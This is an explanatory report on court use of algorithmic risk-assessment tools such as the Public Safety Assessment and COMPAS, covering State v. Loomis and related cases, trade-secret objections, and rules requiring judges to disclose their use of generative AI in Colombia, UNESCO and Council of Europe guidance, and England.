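# Disclosure and human authority over algorithmic decision-support tools in courts

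## What are algorithmic decision-support tools, and what do courts use them for?

An algorithmic decision-support tool is software whose output a judge or a member of court staff may take into account, while a person formally decides the case. Courts use these tools to estimate whether a defendant will miss a hearing or be arrested again, suggest sentences, find similar past cases, summarize files and draft rulings. Their use raises the questions of whether the people in a case have a right to know about the tool, and whether its advice can determine outcomes in practice even though it is not binding.

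Algorithmic tools include more than artificial intelligence. An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for turning inputs into an output, and some of the tools that matter most to defendants are short tables of points that anyone could add up on paper. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judging, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) conclude that most risk instruments now in use rely on older statistical methods. They found only one working tool that uses advanced machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board.

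### Three kinds of tool

A risk assessment instrument is a scoring method that estimates how likely a person is to miss court, or to be arrested or convicted again. Judges use these instruments mainly before trial and at sentencing. Before trial, court or county agency staff complete the instrument from records, sometimes after an interview, and the judge gets a short report at the hearing on whether to release the defendant. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Pretrial Assessment Research Summary* (2023) cites a 2019 survey in which close to two-thirds of US jurisdictions used a pretrial tool. At sentencing, the instruments estimate the likelihood of reoffending over a longer period. *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* (Fazel, Burghart and colleagues, 2022) lists 11 commonly used tools and notes that their results can affect the choice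 between prison and a community sentence, the length of the term, and restrictions such as electronic tagging.

Other tools suggest a sentence or retrieve similar cases. A judge or clerk enters the offense and the main facts, and the software returns a proposed sentence, a range, or a list of earlier decisions ranked by similarity. Someone has to decide beforehand which features make cases similar. These results are much harder to evaluate than a risk score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi focused on risk assessment partly because a missed hearing or a new arrest provides a fairly clear benchmark, while there is no such benchmark for the legal correctness of an opinion or the right size of a damages award. Suggested sentences have the same problem, because even if they match what judges did in the past, those judges may have been wrong.

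Generative AI, which produces text in response to a request, is the newest of these tools in courts. A judge or law clerk can use it in chambers (the judge's office) at any point from the first filing to the final ruling to produce a summary, a research memo or a draft.

In *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) surveyed US federal judges about these tools in December 2025. The team, mostly at Northwestern University, randomly sampled 502 of 1,738 active judges, taking about the same share of bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges. The Sedona Conference, a legal research institute, published the results. Of the 112 judges who answered, about 62% had used at least one of twelve listed AI tools in their work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily. The most widely used tool was the AI features of Westlaw, a legal database (38.4%), while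 28.6% had used ChatGPT. Legal research was the most common purpose (30%), followed by reviewing documents (15.5%). Very few judges reported using AI to draft orders or other case documents (1.8%), "inform decisions" (4.5%) or "make decisions" (1.8%, or two judges).

Fewer than one in four of the sampled judges replied, and the margin of error is plus or minus nine percentage points for a question that splits the judges evenly. Only six appeals judges took part. Judges with a keen interest in AI may have been more likely to answer, and judges who wanted to hide their use of it may have been less likely to. The questionnaire did not define "AI," and fifteen judges who reported using a listed tool then ticked "I don't use AI in my work." The survey also omits state courts, where most American judges sit, and its answers are now a year old. It does not count risk scores, so a magistrate judge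 who reads one every morning but never uses a chatbot could truthfully have answered "never."

Judges thought that their staff used AI somewhat more than they did, and 39.8% reported that others in chambers used it for legal research. Several added that they did not know what their staff did with it, and 24.1% had no official policy. A judge who does not know how staff use AI could not reliably disclose that use to the parties, even if a rule required it.

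### The Public Safety Assessment, from record to order

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is the easiest of these tools to follow from start to finish because its makers publish the whole calculation. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation, an American philanthropy, developed it in 2013 for pretrial hearings. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), the national initiative that supports its use, reports that the researchers began with 1.5 million cases from nearly 300 jurisdictions and could use about half. In the rest, either the data were incomplete or the defendant had stayed in jail, so the researchers could not observe what would have happened after release. They chose nine factors that best predicted three outcomes: missing a hearing, a new arrest, and a new arrest for a violent offense. All nine come from official records, and the tool does not use race or gender.

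Take a hypothetical defendant, a woman of 30 whom the police have arrested for shoplifting. She has another charge pending, one misdemeanor conviction for which she served 30 days in jail, and one missed hearing last year. The scoring tables in APPR's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) give her these points:

| Factor | Her record | Missed court | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
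| Age at arrest | 30 | – | 0 | – |
| Current offense violent (one point more if aged 20 or under) | No | – | – | 0 |
| Charge pending at time of arrest | Yes | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanor conviction | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Prior felony conviction | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prior violent conviction | No | – | 0 | 0 |
| Missed hearing in past two years | One | 2 | 1 | – |
| Missed hearing longer ago | No | 0 | – | – |
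| Prior sentence to incarceration | Yes | – | 2 | – |
| **Points** | | 4 of 7 | 7 of 13 | 2 of 7 |
| **Result** | | Score 4 of 6 | Score 5 of 6 | No flag |

A felony conviction on top of the misdemeanor would add a point only in the new-arrest column, because the other two columns give a single point for having any conviction. The points convert to a scale from 1 to 6. For missed court, 3 or 4 points become a score of 4, and for a new arrest, 7 or 8 points become a score of 5. For violence, the report shows only a yes-or-no flag, which is yes at 4 points or more.

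According to APPR's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix*, the PSA on its own does not direct a judge to release or detain anyone and recommends no particular conditions. A local team, usually including judges, prosecutors, defense lawyers and jail staff, decides what the scores lead to by filling in a matrix, a grid with one score along each side and a level of release in each box.

Montana Courts' *Montana Pretrial Release Conditions Matrix* (2026) assigns this woman's two scores to Release Level 2, which consists of court reminders, the ordinary duties to attend hearings and obey the law, and a check-in at least once a month, possibly by telephone. Dane County, Wisconsin, used a different grid during a field trial of the PSA and has since changed it. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021) reports that a score of 5 or more on either scale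 in that grid produced a recommendation of cash bail, money that the defendant must deposit to be released. The same record and scoring therefore lead to a monthly check-in under Montana's matrix and, if the judge follows the recommendation, to cash bail under the grid from Dane County's trial.

Imai, Jiang and colleagues, who ran the Dane County trial, describe the last steps in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2022). Employees of the clerk's office searched online records, calculated the scores and gave the judge a printout with the scores, the recommendation, and the age and criminal history used to calculate them. The judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest. The defense lawyer sometimes described the defendant's job, family and years in the area, and the prosecutor sometimes added details about the arrest or criminal record.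 The judge could accept, modify or ignore the recommendation when making the order. Software now calculates the scores. APPR's *PSA Requirements* (2022) forbid scoring by hand, and the *PSA Scoring App* applies the local matrix and prepares the report.

People made choices throughout this process. The weights began as statistical estimates, which the developers appear to have rounded to whole numbers to make scoring easier. A pending charge, an accusation that no court has yet found proved, adds three points toward a new arrest, more than any other answer on that scale. Without it, the woman's new-arrest score would fall from 5 to 3, which means Level 1 in Montana and release without payment under the Dane County grid. Cut-offs matter just as much. If she were 22 rather than 23 or older, two extra points would raise her score to 6 and move her to Level 3 in Montana, with check-ins twice a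 month.

The matrix leaves the most room for policy choices. APPR's *Responsible Use of the PSA* advises jurisdictions to leave detention and money conditions out of it, to avoid automatic increases for particular charges, and not to color boxes orange or red, because the shading may alarm judges needlessly. Montana's matrix nonetheless raises the level automatically for repeat drunk driving and for assault on a partner or family member, and it allows money conditions at Level 3. In *Evidence to Move Forward*, Lovins and Magnuson (2026) report that judges in Multnomah County, Oregon, by contrast, use the scores only to set how closely staff monitor a person after release. The *PSA Requirements* call for all three results on every report, but the county leaves the violence flag off the judge's report because its officials feared it would misinform judges.

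The two scores and the absence of a flag are information. "Cash bail" or "Release Level 2" is a recommendation, since it names an action. The judge's order is the decision. A defense lawyer can accept that the score is 5 and still argue that the county had no good reason to tie a 5 to cash bail, but only if the lawyer can see which part of the output is calculated and which part is county policy. The line between information and recommendation is less clear in other tools. A list of similar cases is information, though whoever ranked it has chosen what the judge reads first. A draft ruling contains a recommended result and the reasons for it.

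### Predictive accuracy and the single case

Researchers usually grade risk instruments by the area under the curve, or AUC. For missed court dates, the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen person who missed court had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is a perfect ranking. *Predictive validity of pretrial risk assessments* (Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 11 studies of six pretrial instruments, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report its AUC range as 0.64 to 0.73. For sentencing tools, Fazel and colleagues found AUCs of 0.57 to 0.75 in independent studies with more than 500 participants. Lovins and Magnuson tested the PSA on 7,077 people in Multnomah County and found AUCs of 0.633 for missed court, 0.658 for a new arrest and 0.524 for the violence flag.

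Researchers rate these numbers differently. Desmarais and colleagues describe the findings in their review as typically "good to excellent." On the scale that Lovins and Magnuson use, 0.633 is "acceptable," and they add that values above 0.70 are rare for criminal justice tools. Fazel and colleagues don't label particular AUC values, because thresholds vary so much between studies, but they rate the sentencing tools overall as "poor to moderate." A defendant therefore learns very little from hearing that a tool has been "validated" unless the AUC value is also given.

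The AUC measures ranking, so it cannot show whether the percentages printed beside the scores are right. That property is called calibration, and only two of the 36 studies that Fazel and colleagues examined reported it. Montana's figures show why it matters. In the Montana Pretrial Advisory Committee's *Montana Pretrial Release Guide* (2021), 79% of people with the hypothetical woman's missed-court score came to court, and 67% of people with her new-arrest score stayed free of arrest. In the 2026 version, the figures are 70% and 57%, but the release levels in the boxes are the same. In California, the Superior Court of Calaveras County's *Sample Release Matrix, using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA)* prints percentages that match, in all but one place, those from the jurisdictions whose data were used to build the tool, so they seem to describe people in other places.

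Poor records can also prevent researchers from checking how well a tool works. In *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment*, Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg (2025) evaluated the PSA in New Mexico, where 12 of 13 judicial districts use it. Problems with jail data cut their sample from 53,268 possible cases to 10,872. Race and ethnicity were missing for 64.6% of the remaining cases, so they could not test whether the scores work equally well across racial and ethnic groups. Where studies allowed a comparison, Desmarais and colleagues found that accuracy was generally similar across racial groups, although it was notably worse for defendants of color in three comparisons.

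Even a well-calibrated rate describes a group. Of every 100 people in Montana with the woman's new-arrest score, 57 stay free of arrest, and nothing in her nine answers shows whether she will be one of them. Lovins and Magnuson likewise note that the PSA does not give the actual probability that a single person will miss court or face a new arrest. In Multnomah County, 10.1% of people with the violence flag had a new arrest for violence, against 5.8% of the rest. But only 485 people had the flag, and the rates work out to roughly 49 violent rearrests among them and about 380 among everyone else. A judge who assumed that all flagged people would be rearrested for violence, and that no one else would, would be wrong about roughly nine in ten of those flagged and would miss most of the violent rearrests.

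### What a party might be told

"Disclosing the tool" can mean telling a party any of four things, and each lets her do something different.

A court makes an institutional disclosure when it states that it owns or licenses a tool. Montana's published matrix is an example. Anyone can read such a disclosure and object to the policy, but the woman can't learn anything from it about her own hearing.

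In case-level disclosure, a court tells a defendant that it used the tool in her case. This is separate from disclosing that the county has the tool. In the Dane County trial, for example, staff gave the judge the PSA printout only when the case number ended in an even digit, so a defendant who knew only that the county had the PSA could not have told whether the judge had seen her scores.

She can also see the scores, the recommendation and the answers they are based on, so she can now look for mistakes. Perhaps the prosecutor had dropped the pending charge a week before her arrest, but the database still listed it.

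To show that the mistake matters, she needs to know how the tool works. With the points table and the Dane County grid, her lawyer can redo the sum in a minute and tell the judge that the correct new-arrest score is 3, and that this changes the recommendation from cash bail to release on a signed promise to return. Contestability in practice requires all of these kinds of knowledge.

Few tools are so easy to check. A memo or draft from generative AI has no table of points to recalculate, and it usually stays among the judge's private working papers. With COMPAS, the commercial risk instrument at issue in Wisconsin's *Loomis* case, a defendant can learn the scores without learning how the company that sells it calculated them.

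## Must a defendant be told about a risk score and how it works?

In the United States, defendants can usually see a risk score that forms part of the report a judge reads before sentencing, but they have had much less success finding out how the software produced it. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Justice Ann Walsh Bradley wrote for the Wisconsin Supreme Court that a judge may consider a COMPAS score even though the company that sells the tool keeps its weights secret from both the judge and the defendant.

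Eric Loomis, the defendant, based his case on an older rule against sentencing people on secret information. In *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), a judge had imposed a death sentence partly on the basis of a presentence report, which officials prepare to give the judge background for sentencing, without showing the lawyers all of it. The leading opinion in the US Supreme Court concluded that this denied the defendant due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, because he had no opportunity to deny or explain the information. Bradley recounts that Wisconsin's court of appeals extended the rule to lesser sentences in 1989, reasoning that nobody is better placed than the defendant to correct mistakes in the report. The rule is harder to apply to a risk score, because a defendant can read every number and still be unable to tell whether the score is right.

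### The score in Loomis's file

In 2013, prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, charged Loomis with five counts, alleging that he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without the owner's consent. The prosecutors dropped the other three on terms that let the judge consider them at sentencing.

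The presentence report included a COMPAS assessment. Northpointe had designed COMPAS to help corrections departments place offenders, supervise them and plan their treatment. The assessment draws on the defendant's criminal file and an interview, and it shows the risks of pretrial, general and violent reoffending as three bars, each on a scale from one to ten. Loomis scored as high risk on all three. The report warned that the scores were not meant to determine whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence should be.

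The prosecutor nevertheless asked the judge to use the scores in choosing the sentence. Judge Scott Horne told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community. He then ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history (including his record under supervision), and the risk assessment tools. He imposed two consecutive terms totaling six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

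Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. His expert witness, David Thompson, testified that the judge could not know how COMPAS had compared Loomis with other people, or even whether those people lived in Wisconsin, New York or California. Thompson feared that judges would give the scores too much weight. The state's *Brief of Plaintiff-Respondent* (Schimel and Remington, 2016) pointed out that he had also agreed that everything COMPAS measures is relevant to sentencing, and that judges could use it to identify treatment needs. Judge Horne refused a new hearing and said that the sentence would have been exactly the same if COMPAS had never been in the report.

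### Accuracy, group data and gender

Loomis argued that the secrecy of COMPAS kept him from checking the accuracy of the information used against him. He also argued that using the score meant judging him as a member of a group and taking his gender into account.

Bradley found the comparison with *Gardner* imperfect on the question of accuracy, because Loomis had the same copy of the assessment as the judge. It contained the scores and a list of 21 questions and answers about his record, including 12 earlier arrests and four new charges or arrests while on probation. He could correct any wrong answer and argue that other facts showed the scores were inaccurate. He could not see how much each answer counted or how Northpointe turned the answers into scores.

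This reasoning works well for wrong inputs but poorly for the calculation. If Loomis had shown that the correct number of arrests was nine, neither he nor the judge could have told whether the correction lowered a risk score from 8 to 6 or left it unchanged. The corrections department could have found out by rerunning the software with the correct number, without revealing the weights. But that would not have shown whether the weights made sense. A lawyer can dispute the weights in the Public Safety Assessment because its points table is published.

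Bradley accepted that Loomis had a right to accurate information whatever the limits of *Gardner*, so she turned to the research on COMPAS. A 2012 New York study found its predictive accuracy satisfactory. A 2007 report for California's corrections department found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending among the state's prisoners. A 2010 follow-up found that the general scale met the conventional accuracy standard of 0.70 but the violence scale did not. The news organization ProPublica had just reported that, in Broward County, Florida, the tool was far more likely to wrongly rate Black defendants than white defendants as high risk, a finding that Northpointe disputed. Wisconsin had not yet finished testing COMPAS on its own population.

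The court did not resolve these disagreements. Bradley wrote that it was in no position to judge the science. Because the rules of evidence do not apply at sentencing, she also did not have to decide whether COMPAS would pass the reliability test for expert evidence at trial. The court let judges keep using the scores without itself finding them reliable, and it relied on a written warning to address the doubts.

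The objection about group data concerned what the score means. COMPAS groups a defendant with people who have similar records, much as a car insurer groups drivers. Guidance from Wisconsin's corrections department acknowledged that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a history of failing under supervision would score medium or high for violence even if they had never committed a violent offense. Bradley agreed that a sentence determined by such a score would raise a due process problem, but she reasoned that the score gives the judge a fuller picture of the individual when it is one fact among many. She expected judges to disregard scores that did not fit the person, just as the department expected its staff to disagree with the tool in about 10% of cases.

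Loomis contended that COMPAS counted gender as a risk factor. The state replied that COMPAS only compared each offender with others of the same gender. Because the method was secret, nobody in the courtroom could establish which was true. Bradley held that using gender made the scores more accurate, because men and women reoffend at different rates, and that Loomis had not proved that the judge relied on his gender. She did not rule on equal protection, the constitutional limit on treating groups differently, because Loomis had not raised it.

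The justices knew little more about how COMPAS worked than Loomis did. In a separate opinion, Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that the court had repeatedly asked the lawyers on both sides about this and had received few answers. Northpointe had asked to file a brief about its product, and the court had refused without giving a reason. Abrahamson called the refusal a mistake. The court could have read the brief with the company's financial interest in mind, and it was already citing Northpointe's publications.

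### The written warning

Bradley allowed judges to use COMPAS for diverting low-risk offenders from prison, for assessing whether a person would be safe to supervise in the community, and for setting the conditions of supervision. They may not use it to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and it may not be the determinative factor in deciding whether supervision in the community would be safe and effective. The judge must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Any presentence report with a COMPAS assessment must state the limits in writing, together with five cautions:

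- Northpointe has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how it weighs factors and calculates scores.
- The scores rest on group data, so they can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether the scores disproportionately classify minority offenders as higher risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin. Users must keep monitoring such tools and adjusting them as populations change.
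- Northpointe intended COMPAS for corrections decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, and did not develop it for sentencing.

Bradley wanted officials to update the cautions as evidence came in. For example, they would replace the caution about the national sample once a Wisconsin study was completed.

A judge may use COMPAS to help find whether a defendant is too dangerous to supervise in the community, but the score may not determine whether the defendant goes to prison. The permitted and forbidden uses are hard to separate because a finding of dangerousness usually leads to prison. Horne made that finding and ruled out probation in the same statement.

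A *Harvard Law Review* comment on the case (2017) argued that the warning's cautions do not show how strong the criticisms of the tools are, that judges lack the ability to evaluate the tools, and that the court overlooked the pressures on judges to use them. A judge who reads the caution about the national sample, for example, still does not know whether people in Wisconsin reoffend more or less often than their scores suggest, and so cannot tell whether to adjust the scores up or down. Local figures for COMPAS, like those in Montana's pretrial guide, would address part of the criticism. Judges would need separate figures by race to correct for racial differences in error.

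The state mainly replied that judges do worse without scores. Schimel and Remington argued that judges have to predict reoffending in any case and that their intuitions are notoriously imperfect. Even Loomis's expert thought that combining statistics with professional judgment led to the best decisions. Bradley also worried about decisions made on instinct, and she thought the cautions would help judges give the score its proper weight. Human error is a good reason to use a well-tested tool, but it does not justify keeping the tool secret or using it at sentencing in Wisconsin before checking it on people there.

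### Did the score decide the sentence or corroborate it?

Because a score may not be determinative, an appeal court has to work out what the sentencing judge would have done without the score. In *Loomis*, the most direct evidence was the explanation that the judge, Horne, gave after Loomis had challenged the sentence. Horne said he had reached his view from the crime and Loomis's history, and that COMPAS had then reinforced it. Bradley accepted this and concluded that Horne had essentially given the score "little or no weight." At the original hearing, however, Horne had named the risk tools as one of his three reasons for refusing probation.

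The sentence did have other support. Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged it if the judge had never mentioned COMPAS. This shows that a judge could properly have imposed the sentence without the score, but not that Horne would have.

The test is also easy to pass. Northpointe's guide describes the risk scores as based largely on criminal history, so almost anyone with a high score will have a record that the judge can cite as an independent reason. The same arrests then count once as history and again in the score, and a sentence that depends on both can look as if the history alone would justify it.

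In another separate opinion, Chief Justice Patience Roggensack tried to make the rule more precise. She wrote that judges may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it, in the sense of depending on it for the sentence. The difference is real, but it lies in the judge's mind, so two judges could give identical explanations in court even if the score had changed only one judge's decision. An appeal court can catch a judge who offers no reason except the score, or who openly says that the score settled the matter, but it has little chance of detecting that a score tipped a close case.

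Abrahamson would have required judges to explain on the record the tool's relevance, strengths and weaknesses. That would give an appeal court more to examine, although the court would still be relying on the judge's own account. Experiments like the one in Dane County can show whether scores change decisions overall, but not whether a score changed the decision in a particular defendant's case.

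Horne's statement also helped keep the case out of the US Supreme Court. The justices asked the Solicitor General, who represents the federal government there, whether they should hear it. According to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *Solicitor General files amicus brief regarding COMPAS in Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2017), the Solicitor General replied that risk assessments raised new constitutional questions that might deserve the Court's attention in a future case. The Solicitor General considered this case a poor choice, partly because the Wisconsin court had approved COMPAS only for narrow purposes and both courts had concluded that the sentence would have been the same without it. The Supreme Court declined to hear the appeal (*Loomis v. Wisconsin*, 2017). A refusal is not a ruling on the merits, so the Wisconsin decision binds only that state's courts.

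### Indiana, Kansas and Iowa

Indiana's highest court considered similar questions six years before *Loomis* and gave defendants less. Anthony Malenchik had pleaded guilty to receiving stolen property and admitted to being a habitual offender. His presentence report gave him 41 points, a high-risk score, on the Level of Service Inventory-Revised (LSI-R), a widely used questionnaire about an offender's record and circumstances. In *Malenchik v. State*, Justice Dickson (2010) held that such a score is neither an aggravating nor a mitigating circumstance (a fact that counts toward a longer or shorter sentence) and may not be used to set the sentence's total length. A judge may use the score to decide how the offender serves the sentence, including whether to suspend all or part of it, so the score can still make the difference between prison and probation.

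The rule applies to low scores too. In the companion case, *J.S. v. State* (Dickson, 2010), the defendant complained that the trial court gave him no credit for a fairly low LSI-R score.

Malenchik also objected that defense lawyers did not receive the scoring sheets before the hearing. Dickson answered that defendants get the presentence report, can see the results in it, and can present contrary evidence or challenge how staff did the assessment. But staff who complete the LSI-R make subjective ratings of things such as a defendant's companions, use of time and attitudes, often by choosing how much "need for improvement" they see. Unlike Loomis, who at least had his list of answers, a defendant without the sheets may not know which of these ratings to dispute.

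Dickson was also more enthusiastic about the tools than Bradley was. He wrote that judges should consider the scores if possible, and he required no warning about their limits. He answered the complaint that scores repeat facts the judge already has by saying that sentencing judges often hear the same fact from several sources. That is a fair reason not to exclude a score, but it doesn't help an appeal court work out how much the repetition mattered.

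Kansas gave a defendant more disclosure than either of those states. John Walls had pleaded no contest to making a criminal threat, and the sentencing guidelines called for probation. State law let the judge place him under community corrections, instead of the court's own probation staff, only if the LSI-R rated him at least moderate risk. It rated him high risk. Walls thought the rating was wrong because he had no violent record and no drug or alcohol problem, but the trial court let his lawyer see only a cover page with totals under general headings.

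The Kansas Court of Appeals, in *State v. Walls* (2017), vacated the sentence. It held that the refusal had violated a state statute on presentence reports and Walls's right to due process, and it ordered the trial court to hand over the complete assessment, including the questions, the answers and the points for each. The score had necessarily mattered, because the judge could not lawfully have chosen community corrections without it. Points for each answer also reveal much of what Loomis could not see. However, the decision is unpublished, which reduces its weight as precedent, and the court excluded proprietary material from its order, noting that Walls had not asked for any. The *2024 Kansas Statutes* (2024) now make risk and needs assessments available to the parties but not to the public.

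Iowa's courts have mostly avoided the constitutional question. Montez Guise pleaded guilty to burglary under an agreement in which prosecutors recommended a suspended sentence. His presentence report had one sentence on a tool called the Iowa Risk Revised, which indicated that he needed intensive supervision. The trial judge gave this risk level as a reason for rejecting the agreement and sentenced him to up to ten years in prison. This seems to be much stronger evidence that a score affected a sentence than anything in *Loomis*. But in *State v. Guise*, Justice Wiggins (2018) held that the Iowa Supreme Court could not decide the due process claim because Guise's lawyer had not objected at the hearing.

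In a concurring opinion, Justice Appel explained why an objection is difficult to make in practice. Defendants usually receive the presentence report only a few days before the hearing. A serious challenge to a tool's reliability would probably require an expert, court approval to pay for one if the defendant is poor, and time for the state to find its own expert. This could take weeks, and a defendant who expected probation might have to spend them in jail. Appel also asked whether the Iowa tool counted arrests that had not led to convictions. Iowa judges may not consider such arrests directly, but a judge who relied on the score could be influenced by them without knowing it. He concluded that judges should not use a score unless the defendant has had an adequate opportunity to challenge it.

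The following year, Wiggins (2019) held in *State v. Headley* that risk scores are, on their face, "pertinent information" that Iowa judges may consider. The court again did not decide the tools' validity or the due process question, because Evan Headley's lawyer had told the trial judge that he had no corrections to the report. The Iowa Court of Appeals (2020) relied on *Headley* to reject nearly identical claims. Sean Sheets later made the opposite complaint, that his judge had failed to recognize that judges may consider risk information. Senior Judge Bower's opinion for the Court of Appeals in *Sean Ryan Sheets v. State of Iowa* (2025) ordered a new sentencing. Iowa courts do enforce access to the report itself. In an opinion by Judge Tabor, the Court of Appeals vacated a sentence because the defense lawyer had been unable to see the presentence report before sentencing.

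The Kansas and Iowa courts decided these cases based on local statutes, missing documents and missed objections. None of the decisions settled whether a defendant can demand to see the weights used in a commercial tool.

### Trade secrets and ways around them

Northpointe treats the calculations in COMPAS as a trade secret, which is information that is valuable to a business because its competitors do not have it. If the company had to publish them whenever a defendant asked, rivals could copy the product, and companies might stop investing in such tools. The strength of this objection depends on how much accuracy the secret calculations add. Abrahamson cites a 2014 study by Sheldon Zhang and colleagues in which a model using only four facts (gender, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests) predicted arrests as well as COMPAS did. If that holds generally, courts would lose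 little accuracy by switching to a formula they can publish.

A court that wants to keep a commercial tool could issue a protective order letting the defendant's lawyer and expert study the calculations but forbidding them to share the information. Courts routinely do this in disputes between companies. The *Loomis* opinion mentions no request for such an order. Loomis argued that judges should never consider COMPAS at sentencing, so the court did not have to decide whether his expert could examine the weights in confidence. A protective order would address much of the company's objection, but it would not remove the cost and delay that Appel described.

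Independent audits avoid some of that burden, since one study can serve thousands of defendants. Researchers can compare people's scores with what they later did, and compare error rates between racial groups, without knowing the formula, as ProPublica did with COMPAS. An audit can show that a tool is inaccurate on average or treats one group worse, but it cannot find a mistake in one defendant's calculation. Its results may not hold in another place or time, which is why the *Loomis* warning calls for continued monitoring.

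A simple published formula, like that of the Public Safety Assessment, removes the need for a special order. Governments can require one when they buy a tool, or at least make confidential access for defendants a condition of the contract. A published formula can still have poorly chosen weights, and even a simple one needs testing on local people. But a simple published formula would be especially useful at a bail hearing, where a lawyer may have only minutes with the file and no time to find an expert or negotiate access to a company's software.

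## Must judges say when they have used generative AI?

Judges in Colombia have to disclose their use of generative AI. Judges in England and Wales and in New Zealand generally do not have to, and California mostly leaves the choice to the judge.

Eric Loomis knew that a risk score existed because it was in his presentence report. When a judge asks a chatbot to summarize a witness statement or draft a few paragraphs, the parties normally see only the finished ruling. Unless someone tells them about the chatbot, they cannot ask the kind of questions that Loomis asked about COMPAS.

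### Colombia's duty to disclose

The Colombian rule grew out of a case about an autistic boy's medical costs. His mother asked a court to exempt him from his health insurer's fees and to make the insurer pay for his transport to therapy. She won, and in January 2023 an appeal judge upheld the decision. The judge also put questions to ChatGPT 3.5 and copied the answers into the judgment.

Colombia's Constitutional Court then reviewed the case in *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (Corte Constitucional, 2024). It considered, among other issues, whether a judge or a chatbot had decided the appeal, and concluded that the judge had. In the appeal judgment, the judge had set out a position, the constitutional rules, a precedent with matching facts and the solution before turning to ChatGPT. The court therefore found no violation of due process.

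That evidence is weaker than it looks, because the order of the paragraphs shows only how the judge presented the reasoning. A judge could easily consult ChatGPT first and write about it last. But the court could examine this evidence only because the judge had disclosed the exchange.

The Colombian court still found that the judge had not fully met the standards of transparency and responsibility. It set out twelve criteria for future cases. The transparency criterion requires judges to show clearly and precisely how they used an AI tool, how extensively they used it, and where its results appear in the proceedings or the decision. The parties must have full knowledge of this and a real opportunity to contest it, so a vague statement that "AI assisted with this ruling" would not satisfy the requirement.

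The court ordered the Higher Council of the Judiciary, which administers Colombia's courts, to publish guidelines, and the council did so in *Agreement PCSJA24-12243* (2024). In a survey the council ran in July 2024, about 30% of the judges and staff who responded had used AI tools in their work, mostly free or commercial chatbots, and almost 92% wanted guidelines. The Universidad de los Andes lists the agreement as in force and mandatory.

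Article 10 of the agreement contains a general duty to report any use of generative AI to support the work of the courts. It becomes much more demanding when the use ends up affecting a decision on the substance of a case. The judge must then record:

- the name of the tool, the model and the company that provides it
- the date of use
- the purpose, the details of how the judge used the tool, and the prompts (the instructions that the judge typed in)
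- a confirmation that the judge read, understood and accepted the terms of use
- the exact location of any text that the tool produced, which the judge must set apart with quotation marks, bold type or something similar

The judge can put all this in the ruling, a footnote, an annex or the case file. The Higher Council of the Judiciary asks for special care about transparency in certain uses, including summaries of facts and testimony.

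A party who receives this record can see whether the judge asked a leading question, run the same prompt herself, and compare the chatbot's summary with the testimony. The scheme's weakness is that it depends on judges to report their own use of AI. A judge who pastes in a paragraph without marking it leaves no obvious trace, and keeping the full record takes time, which gives a busy judge a reason to skip it. The Corte Constitucional seems to have anticipated this, since it also urged the council to find ways of identifying the cases in which judges had used AI.

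### International guidelines

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, advised Colombia on its agreement and has written guidelines for courts worldwide. In a draft revised in May 2025, it told judges to disclose when they use generative AI to draft rulings or other documents with legal consequences, and to put the chatbot's text in quotation marks with a citation. That wording appears in the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Judicial officer guidelines to support the safe use of AI*, part of a report that reached the parliament of Victoria, Australia, in February 2026. According to Digital Watch's *UNESCO launches AI guidelines for courts and tribunals*, UNESCO scheduled the launch of the final version for December 2025. The final version has 15 principles, two more than the draft, so the passage on disclosure may also have changed.

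The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the European Union, took a similar position the same month through its commission on the efficiency of justice, CEPEJ. Under CEPEJ's *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* (2025), courts should document any use of generative AI in judicial decision-making, and the parties have a right to know which elements of a ruling it assisted. CEPEJ does not ask for prompts or dates. Litigants cannot enforce the guidelines unless national law contains an equivalent rule. When CEPEJ surveyed 43 member states in October 2025, 33 answered, and 46% of those confirmed that their courts used generative AI.

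A few other courts have adopted their own disclosure duties. Paraguay's Supreme Court requires disclosure when AI tools influence judicial processes, according to Digital Watch's *Paraguay introduces AI rules for courts with UNESCO support and human oversight*. In South Korea, a research society on AI in the courts announced guidelines in February 2025. According to the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *International guidelines for court users, judicial officers and court staff*, they require judges to give sufficient information about their use of AI in criminal matters where it significantly affects the defendant's right to a defense. Limiting the duty to significant effects seems a sensible way to reduce paperwork, although a judge has to decide how much the AI mattered before the defendant hears about it.

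### Courts that leave it to the judge or require nothing

The current English guidance is the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), which replaced a version from April of that year. It states that judges "are not generally obliged to describe the research or preparatory work" behind a judgment. Generative AI can be a useful secondary tool if judges follow the rest of the guidance. They must always read the underlying documents, check the tool's output and take personal responsibility for everything issued in their name. The guidance recommends against using AI for legal research or legal analysis, but is less restrictive about summaries.

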